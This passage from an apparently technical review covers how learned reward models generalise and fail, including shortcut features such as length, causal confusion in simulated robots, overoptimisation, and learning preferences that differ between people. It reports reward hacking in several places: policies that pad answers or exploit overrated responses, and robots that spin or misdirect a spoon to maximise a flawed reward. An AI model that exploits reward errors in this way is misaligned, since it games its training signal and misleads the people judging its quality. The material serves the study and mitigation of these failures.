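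The explanation is correct, but it also applies to problems where extrapolation works. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of distant exoplanets from data on planets close to their stars. An ordinary network was wrong by 79%. A linear model using logarithms was wrong by only 3.8%, because Kepler's third law is linear in logarithms. A flexible network given the same logarithms was still wrong by 61%, so good features were not enough. The model also had to continue the trend correctly beyond the training data.

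Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. By this standard, a close fit to the training data is no evidence of how the model will behave outside it.

The criterion explains the orbits well but is less helpful for reward models, because nobody has an exact law of human preference to compare them with. A reward model also doesn't need exact values, because it only has to put the answers in the right order. The chat-trained reward models of Razin and colleagues were far from perfect on mathematics and code but well above chance, and a useful theory would have to predict such partial success.

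The theorems also concern idealised networks, and modest changes to a network can reverse their conclusions. Wu and colleagues extend the result on straight-line extrapolation to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, but they also prove that networks which multiply internal quantities can extrapolate as polynomials. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that the output of networks built from tanh or sigmoid units, which level off, approaches a constant exponentially fast. Their proof covers only networks with a single input, and the distance at which the output becomes nearly constant depends on the trained weights.

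A network can also behave differently from its individual units. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, grows on one side and flattens on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that their network of GELU units grew without limit in both directions. Language models combine smooth units with multiplication and repeated normalisation, and none of these theorems covers that combination. Even the broad shape of a reward model's extrapolation is therefore unknown, which is a stronger reason for doubt than the general point about data.

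### What counts as far away

Both patterns describe what happens as a case gets farther from the training data, so using them requires a measure of distance. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a formula that Domingos published in 2020. It gives the trained network's output as its starting value plus a contribution from each training example:

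$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1N\sum_i\int_0^T e_i(t)\,S_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

Here $e_i(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$, which measures how far the network still is from the right output at time $t$. The similarity $S_t(x,x_i)$ is the inner product of two gradients. It is large when small weight changes that alter the output for $x_i$ also alter the output for $x$. If training changes only the reward model's final-layer weights, the gradient is the hidden representation, which gives the same kind of sum over training pairs that Razin and colleagues derived.

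By this measure, how close two inputs are can differ greatly from how alike they look. If a new case has no similarity to any training example throughout training, the network's output for it stays at its starting value. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the training methods that developers use, though their assumptions exclude ReLU networks. The formula can explain a prediction after training, but it can't be used to forecast one beforehand, because the similarities change as the network learns.

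Rocha and colleagues give an example in which ordinary distance from the training data was a misleading measure of uncertainty. Their data followed an exact rule for a wave pattern, and a model that recovered the rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Groups of independently trained networks gave confident but wrong answers to these questions, while methods that measure uncertainty by distance rated them the most uncertain of all.

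Even an obvious shift can be hard to detect from a reward model's output. LeVine and colleagues combined the rewards for two answers to a prompt into a score meant to flag unfamiliar cases. The score ranked a pair with translated answers as more unfamiliar than an English pair 73% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the prompt was translated. Guessing would give 50%. A basic weakness of the method is that it uses the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine.

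A reward model built on a pretrained language model also has two sets of training data, the pretraining text and the preference data. A case can be close to one and far from the other, so a single measure of distance from the training data isn't enough. A French summary is outside English preference data but well within the pretraining text of a multilingual language model. The obscure questions used by Kang, Wallace and colleagues resembled the preference data but depended on facts the language model had not learned.

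### Runs that agree on the test and diverge elsewhere

Training the same model several times gives the clearest evidence that ordinary tests don't show how a model will extrapolate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each copy. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text.

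Eisenstein and colleagues tested 25 reward models of each size on held-out comparisons of summaries and of chat answers. Within each size, the standard deviation in accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may matter little because the answers were nearly tied. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers clearly lower than reward models from the same run did. This gap remained in larger models. This suggests that the differences reflect errors inherited from pretraining, and not just random variation in the final training stage.

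*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of BERT, found a similar difference. Runs usually agreed on more than 90% of test examples from the training distribution. On a set of deliberately misleading sentence pairs, runs agreed 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 82% of the time if they did not.

Reward models can differ even when they share the same frozen language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on a frozen Gemma-2B with the same preference data. The variance of the ten rewards for a given answer ranged from 3 to 14 across answers, and constant offsets between the models could not explain all of it. The differences suggest that the preference data did not determine how reward changes along some directions in the representation, or that training stopped before reaching the best solution.

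Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the cause in a setting where they knew the right representation. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, without giving the coordinates. Then they trained each network to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

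The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%, and just two of those were among the tenth of networks with the lowest loss. Median accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was 89%, but many networks that did well on those questions failed on the mixed ones. For most networks, changing the random seed in the second stage of training made much less difference than changing it in pretraining.

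Further experiments suggest that the internal representation is the cause. In a separate version of the set-up, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. Yang and Park also trained two poorly performing networks to copy a good network's internal representation, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Copying the good network's outputs instead made the outputs more alike but left accuracy near 7%.

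City maps are much simpler than human values, and these networks did not learn from preferences. However, copying representations also raised accuracy in Pythia-160M, a small language model, from 26% to 40% on an unfamiliar kind of two-step question. If reward models behave similarly, two of them could match on every ordinary test and still judge an unfamiliar topic or group of people differently, because their underlying language models happened to organise the same knowledge differently.

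More held-out data from the same range as the training data wouldn't reveal differences in how models behave outside that range. Aguilar and colleagues tried holding out data from just beyond the edge of the training interval. With the sine function, this method selected the periodic features in every trial, while ordinary cross-validation selected them in 81% of trials. Developers could do something similar by leaving a whole topic, language or community out of a reward model's training data and testing on it. This would be harder than with the sine function, where the edge of the data is a point on a line, because nobody knows which held-out groups lie just past the edge in a language model's representation and which lie far beyond it.

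## Shortcuts, and what optimisation does with them

Developers can choose which topics or languages to hold out for a test, but they have less control over which answers a language model learns to give during reinforcement learning. Training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Many of these scoring errors come from shortcuts, which are features, such as length, that predict people's choices in the training data but aren't what people value.

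### When length stands in for quality

Suppose people value only the number of correct points in an answer, $c$, so the true reward is $c$. Suppose also that every answer in the training data spends 50 words on each point. If $\ell$ is the length in units of 50 words, then $\ell=c$ for every answer anyone has judged. A reward model of the form

$$\hat r=w_c\,c+w_\ell\,\ell$$

fits the judgments perfectly whenever $w_c+w_\ell=1$. Held-out pairs from the same source can't tell these models apart, because they all predict the same probability for every pair.

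Training still has to settle on one of them. By the update formula of Razin and colleagues, each judgment moves the two weights by the same amount, since the chosen and rejected answers differ equally in points and in length. Starting from zero, both weights end at 0.5. The language model then writes something new:

| Answer | Correct points | Words | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
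| Typical short answer | 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Typical long answer | 4 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded answer | 1 | 500 | 1 | 5.5 |

The reward model predicts that people will choose the padded answer over the typical long one 82% of the time. In fact they would choose the long one 95% of the time. Another 50 words of filler adds another 0.5 to the score, so reinforcement learning encourages more padding.

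In real data, the longer answer is not always better. If it is better in 99 pairs out of 100, the exceptions could in principle teach a reward model to separate length from quality. But a model that relied on length alone would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on a held-out test, which is easy to overlook. Length is only one possible shortcut. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

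### Accurate rewards and failing robots

A reward model can predict preferences accurately and still lead to bad behaviour, which is easiest to demonstrate when the true reward is known. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to do this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 52,326 preference pairs from a known reward, trained a small network on them, and used reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward.

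| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing behaviour above the successful one, so the fault was in the reward, not the reinforcement learning.

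In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth and its signed position relative to the mouth gave much the same ranking. The network learned to reward the signed position, and the robot carried the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly positively correlated with reward in the training data. The robot folded its arm and spun, moving so much faster than in the data that even a small weight on speed produced a huge score.

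Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the reward depends on something that accompanies the cause of people's preferences. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task, but not in the feeding task, where the reward model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance improved sharply once the researchers supplied an input recording whether the robot had scratched. Noisy preference labels made the problem worse, and validation accuracy did not reveal this. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

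### What reward models memorise

These small networks learned from simulated preferences, which leaves open what shortcuts reward models pick up from real people. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this by measuring counterfactual memorisation. For each preference pair, they compared the probability that reward models gave to the person's actual choice with and without that pair in the training data:

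$$\text{CM}=\mathbb E\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb E\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair left out}\big]$$

If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the models got this pair right only by storing it. If they are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.05, and the models could have predicted the choice from other pairs.

To estimate the averages, the researchers trained reward models on 25 subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, and each subset included either all of a person's pairs or none. The first dataset, PRISM, contains 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. The second, the balanced English part of Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, contains 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and the answers in each comparison come from a single model. The researchers then annotated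 every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and looked for the ones that predicted memorisation.

The reward models mainly memorised easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer. They became very confident about the easy pairs they had trained on but were hardly better than usual on similar pairs they had not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would learn general rules for clear cases and memorise the subtle ones. In PRISM, the training loss used the strength of each preference, which may explain part of the result. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models were not directly given that information.

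The reward models also memorised artefacts of how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to recognise the style of popular language models, and did badly on unseen pairs where a person had rejected a popular model's answer. In Community Alignment, predictions were much worse for unseen people with at most a secondary education. Their topics and command of English were similar to other people's, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the researchers conclude that the models memorised the recruitment wave. These people may instead have wanted different things from an answer, which neither their topics nor their command of English would reveal.

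The reward models relied too much on simple cues when they met unseen pairs. They favoured longer, more complex and more compliant answers, and had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs were typically ones where the person had chosen a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models stored many of these exceptions one by one instead of learning when a short answer is better, and still favoured longer answers on new pairs.

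These results are associations, and the individual scores are noisy because each pair was left out of training in only five trials. The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, though a reduced version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Training against known shortcuts

One response is to list the suspected shortcuts and penalise the reward for depending on them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and agreement with the user, and adds two terms to the training loss. The first term enforces a larger reward gap between two answers that look alike on these features, because shortcuts can't explain why one was preferred. The second penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed feature.

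On RM-Bench, the resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, and its overall accuracy was 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next-best model. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, it scored 87.8%, against 83.6% for a standard reward model of the same size. But it scored only 46.9%, below chance, on the RM-Bench pairs where style is most misleading, so style may still affect a model's scores even when they barely correlate with those three cues. The list of features also included creativity and helpfulness, which people may value for their own sake.

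In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead look for the training pairs that encourage shortcuts. They rewrite each chosen answer by fixed rules that neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. If the rewriting greatly changes the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the pair gets less weight in training. For example, if the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the shift of 0.6 reduces the pair's weight from 1 to 0.4. The method recalculates these weights as the model learns, and weights fixed before training did worse than no weighting.

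On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Even 54.4% is only slightly above chance. The method also depends on rules for rewriting text without changing its meaning, and it checks only the chosen answers.

Neither method would help in the length example. Every training pair moves the two weights in the same direction, so changing how much each pair counts makes no difference. Penalising the correlation with length would penalise the correlation with correct points just as much, because the two are identical in that data. Such methods can only make better use of exceptions that the data already contains.

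### Why low average error is not enough

A policy is whatever chooses the answers or actions, here the language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between prediction quality on answers from the policy behind the training comparisons, $\pi_{\text{train}}$, and on answers from the optimised policy, $\pi_\theta$. As a difference in average loss, this is

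$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\ell_{\text{pref}}(\hat r)\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell_{\text{pref}}(\hat r)\big]$$

In the length example, the expected loss is 0.58 on a training pair whose answers differ by one point. It is 1.63 on the pair that compares the padded answer with the typical long one, so the gap on these two pairs is 1.05. A reward model can also fail when it is applied to another dataset, but in that case the new cases don't depend on its mistakes. An optimised policy produces more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

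The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how strong this effect is. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal end point is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If an answer's reward is too high by $e$, the answer becomes $e^{\,e/\beta}$ times too probable compared with correctly scored ones (the first $e$ being the base of natural logarithms).

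Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers. The reward model correctly assigns a reward of 0 to 999 of them, but assigns 3 to the last one, whose true reward is −2. The average error is 0.005. With $\beta=0.5$, optimisation raises the bad answer's share from 0.1% to 29%, and with $\beta=0.25$ it raises it to 99%. The average score is then close to 3, while the average true reward is close to −2. By contrast, adding 5 to every answer's reward would make the average error a thousand times larger but would not change the optimised policy.

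*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy trained on it, rather than by the model's prediction error. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a visual reward model for robots in which averages hid errors on the subset of cases that optimisation amplifies.

### Overoptimisation in language models and planners

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation in 2022 and found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as judged by a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gap between the two models' scores grew predictably with the amount of optimisation, and that models trained with DPO show a similar decline.

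Quality usually rises before it falls, because the answers that gain the most probability at first tend to be good ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a policy with five possible answers. The average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 as optimisation continues. Best-of-n selection reaches 0.68, but as n grows further it converges on one overrated answer with a true reward of 0.10.

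In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found the same problem in simulated robots that use a learned reward to plan each movement. The planner starts from a policy that imitates earlier behaviour, generates 256 variations on its plan and scores them all. It then averages the plans with weights proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$ and carries out the first action. This is the same exponential weighting as in reinforcement learning, so a lower $\lambda$ puts more weight on high-scoring plans. The table gives the true return in three settings; higher is better.

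| Method | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search limited by 100 ranked pairs | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Hard search on the true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

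The reward model trained on human labels had the best held-out accuracy, 97%, but led to the worst result. Under hard search, the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. The cause seems to be the 55 pairs, out of 300, for which the person answered "can't tell". When the researchers labelled all 300 pairs by true return, the robot opened the drawer under hard search in six of ten runs. When they used the same labels but left out the 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. A planner chooses between many similar plans, so it needs the close comparisons that people find hardest.

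Held-out accuracy was a poor guide because it didn't test the models on the planner's own candidate plans. One drawer model had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores for those plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Bakshi and Bose also prove that if a model's scoring errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ across $N$ candidate plans, the gain from picking the top-scoring plan can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as $\sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}$. For 256 plans, that is about $16\sigma_e$.

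Hard search did not always do harm. It helped in a window-opening task with every number of labels tested. Using 2,000 labels made it safe in the drawer task but not in the plate task. The experiments used small networks, and the human labels came only from the two researchers.

### Limits on drift

The most common remedy is to keep the optimised policy close to the starting one. Within each of their tasks, Bakshi and Bose found that the change in true return roughly followed

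$$\Delta J=a\,d-b\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting point, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues had also used. If $a$ is positive, the best distance is $a/2b$. If $a$ is negative, every step away from the starting policy does harm, and the best a limit can do is to prevent movement altogether. For the drawer, $a$ became positive only at around 1,200 labels.

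A limit on drift also applies equally where the reward model is right and where it is wrong, so a limit tight enough to prevent exploitation gives up real improvements too. When Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the training distribution, performance got even worse. They attribute this to the robots exploiting the network that computed the penalty as well.

Bakshi and Bose set the limit by checking how well the reward model ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own plans. This was the safest method they tested, as the table shows, but it was too cautious in the window task. It also used the true return to rank those pairs, which wouldn't be available to a real robot. When one of the training-data labellers ranked the pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. Correcting for the many pairs that labeller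 had marked as ties raised this to ten.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same purpose. Developers can average their scores, or subtract a penalty where the scores disagree. The cautious ensemble in the table subtracts this penalty, which helped a lot with the drawer and simulated labels, but little with human labels and not at all with the plate.

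Disagreement among the members of an ensemble reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose the error of member $m$ on an answer is $b+e_m$, where $b$ is common to all members and the $e_m$ are independent. Averaging many members removes most of the $e_m$ but leaves $b$, which causes no disagreement. In the length example, a hundred reward models trained from zero on the same pairs would all overrate the padded answer by the same amount. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models shared more errors when they shared a pretraining run, and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

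Formenti, Agrawal and Garg's *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses disagreement between models to choose which comparisons people should judge next. They trained five preference models, which predict the chance that one answer beats another, using a language model's judgments in place of people's. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of held-out pairs where the models disagreed least, and on 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps to locate errors, but the overall error rate was 24.3%, so only about a sixth of errors fell in the most disputed tenth.

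To find more errors, they set up a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. One language model is trained to write an answer that causes little disagreement, whatever it is compared with. A second model sees that answer and is trained to write an alternative that causes as much disagreement as possible. After training, 9.6% of the models' comparisons were both highly disputed and wrongly predicted, up from 4.4%.

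This gain is smaller than it looks if human judgments are the scarce resource. Training more than tripled the number of highly disputed comparisons, but only 29.7% of them were errors, compared with an implied rate of about 44% before training. The game therefore produced more comparisons to check without making each check more likely to find an error. Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting these errors makes the preference models more robust.

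### Fresh judgments

Collecting new judgments of the optimised policy's own answers addresses the cause. In the length example, the learned reward gap between the typical long answer and the padded one is $3-9w_\ell$. If people compare the two often enough to reveal the true gap of 3, fitting their judgments requires $w_\ell = 0$, which removes the shortcut.

Bakshi and Bose tested this by using half of their 500 simulated labels on the planner's own behaviour. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, which beat the imitation policy and roughly matched the score from 2,000 labels on the original data.

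A policy trained on the corrected reward can exploit new errors in it, so people have to keep judging the policy's answers. Fresh judgments also won't correct the reward model if the judges share its error. If people are impressed by padding, comparing more padded answers will strengthen the weight on length, and the ensemble will also score padded answers higher.

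## Learning about one person from many others

When people want different things, training a single reward model on more of their judgments gives a better estimate of their average preference, which may suit few of them. But one person can rarely supply enough judgments to train a reward model on those alone. Predicting what that person wants therefore requires using other people's judgments without assuming that everyone agrees.

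### Choosing before or after knowing the person

Barreto and colleagues describe an audience split 51 to 49 between two answers. A pooled system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints the same 49% of people every time. One that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time, and a more accurate estimate of the split would not help in either case.

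Let $\bar z(H)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn person $H$ chooses the first answer. A system that must pick an answer before learning who $H$ is can match the person's choice at most $\max(\mathbb E\bar z,\,1-\mathbb E\bar z)$ of the time. A system that picks afterwards does at least as well:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(\bar z(H),\,1-\bar z(H))\big]\ \ge\ \max\big(\mathbb E\bar z(H),\,1-\mathbb E\bar z(H)\big)$$

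If everyone in the audience always picks their favourite, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.51. If each person picks their favourite only 80% of the time, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is about 0.51. The two sides are equal when everyone has the same favourite.

We can't tell from the pooled percentage how large this gain is. If everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the first answer 51% of the time, the pooled data would look the same as if 51% of people always chose it and the rest never did. But with everyone nearly indifferent, knowing who was choosing wouldn't help.

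### What a pooled model learns when the reasons are hidden

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. The judge's identity is one example, and the instructions the judge followed are another. They prove that with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

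$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b)$$

This is the average probability that people choose answer $a$ over another answer from the set $\mathcal A$. It can fail to reflect how much an answer matters to those who want it. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2, but most users prefer answers that leave the information out, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

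Pooling can also favour an answer that nobody wants much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equal groups judging summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time, so the pooled model ranks it first despite its lower average reward. The pooled ranking also depends on which answers people compared. In another example, raising one answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Both problems also appeared in a real survey about buying electric cars. The top option in the pooled ranking was only the second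 or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in how options were sampled changed the winner.

Pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

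Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how strongly they drive choices. If each person makes one comparison, then even with unlimited people every method has a distortion of at least

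$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta=5$, where people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, this is about 2.5. The distortion of standard RLHF can be far worse, growing exponentially in $\beta$ when training limits how far the model can drift from the starting model. These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose much less.

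### Measuring disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps the pooled data but replaces each answer's single reward with a distribution. In one version the distribution for answer $a$ is normal, with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. When people choose $a$ over $b$, the loss is $-\ln\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution and

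$$d=\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people choose the better answer 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. A summary measure, $r^2$, gives the share of variation in utility that comes from the answers themselves:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)+\mathbb E(\sigma_a^2)}$$

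The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons, half of which judges made based on helpfulness and half based on harmlessness. The normal version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness half and 0.77 when trained only on the harmlessness half. Its $r^2$ was 0.53 when trained on both halves without labels to distinguish them, so the method detected the hidden context.

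The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values, did so 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their mean utility. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of their distributions cut the rate to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, two points below the standard model's.

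*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preference pairs alone cannot determine the mean and spread of each answer's reward. Doubling every mean and spread leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the paper adds judgments of single answers against fixed standards. The spread also combines one person's inconsistent choices with disagreement between people. Most importantly, it can indicate that an answer divides people, but not who would want it.

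### Starting from the group and moving towards the person

If the data record who made each judgment, a hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate each person's values and the spread of values in the group together. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied this idea to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of those saved are young, are doctors or crossed on a red light. Person $i$ has a weight for each feature, and the probability of choosing an outcome is the logistic function of the difference in weighted sums, as in a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. The weights come from a group distribution:

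$$w_i\sim\mathcal N(w^g,\Sigma^g)$$

The vector $w^g$ holds the group's average weights. The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$ shows how much people differ in the weight they give each value, and the other entries show how the weights on different values vary together.

A single weight shows how the estimate moves. Suppose the group's average weight on saving children is $\mu=1$, with a variance between people of $\tau^2=1$. Treat each judgment as a measurement of one person's weight with noise variance $s^2=4$, roughly the information in one choice between evenly matched options that differ by one child. After $n$ judgments with average $\bar x$, the best estimate is

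$$\hat w=\mu+\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+s^2}\,(\bar x-\mu)$$

If the person's own judgments average 3, the estimate moves as follows:

| Judgments | Share of the way to the person's own average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 36 | 90% | 2.8 |

If people in the group differed less, $\tau^2$ would be smaller, and it would take more data from the person to move the estimate away from the group average. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same kind of shrinkage to reward models to correct for differences in how raters use a 0–100 scale.

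Covariance lets a judgment about one value inform the estimate of another. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too. If the two weights have a correlation of 0.8 and the same mean and variance, the eight judgments in the table also raise the estimated weight on pregnancy from 1 to about 2.1, although none involved a pregnant woman. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) similarly uses such relationships to predict a user's unstated preferences from their stated ones. On every dataset, its method did better than sorting users into a few types.

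Kim and colleagues tested their hierarchical model on groups of 4 to 128 people, using each person's first eight judgments for fitting and the remaining five for testing. Eight judgments can't determine 18 weights, so the model also had to draw on the rest of the group's judgments. Its accuracy rose steadily as the group grew, while the accuracy of a model that fitted each person separately stayed flat because it didn't use other people's judgments. The hierarchical model also did better than models with one set of weights for everyone. Since everyone tested had supplied eight judgments for fitting, these results concern new cases for people the model had already seen, though it can treat a newcomer with eight judgments in the same way.

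With far more data, pooling alone predicts decisions in such dilemmas fairly well. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used about 12 million Moral Machine decisions and ignored who made them. A neural network predicted 77.4% of held-out decisions, and a simple weighted sum with a few added moral principles predicted 77.1%. The remaining errors don't show how much a personal model could improve predictions, because they reflect both disagreement between people and individuals' own inconsistency.

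### How much the assumed distribution matters

The formula for $w_i$ assumes that people's values follow a bell curve around the group average, and two follow-up studies give reason to doubt this. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) rebuilt the model for 201 people in a German virtual-reality driving study, and it predicted 82% of their choices. Accuracy improved when Sivill loosened the assumption about how widely people's values spread.

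Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated Moral Machine users, which let them control the true distribution of values. When values were skewed, a pooled neural network trained on 2,000 people predicted better than a hierarchical model that had the true group average and covariance but assumed that values followed a bell curve. The hierarchical model still beat fitting a separate model to each person in every test, so a wrong assumption about the group was better than none. Fine-tuning the network on eight of a person's own judgments made no significant difference. Such a small number of judgments may be more useful for adjusting a small set of personal weights, as reward-feature models do, than a whole network.

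Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured how much data from a group helps predict a new person's choices before that person has chosen anything. They fitted hierarchical models to seven datasets of real choices and predicted the choices of 100 unseen people in each.

| Choice | No data about others | Others' choices | Others' choices and facts about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
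| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
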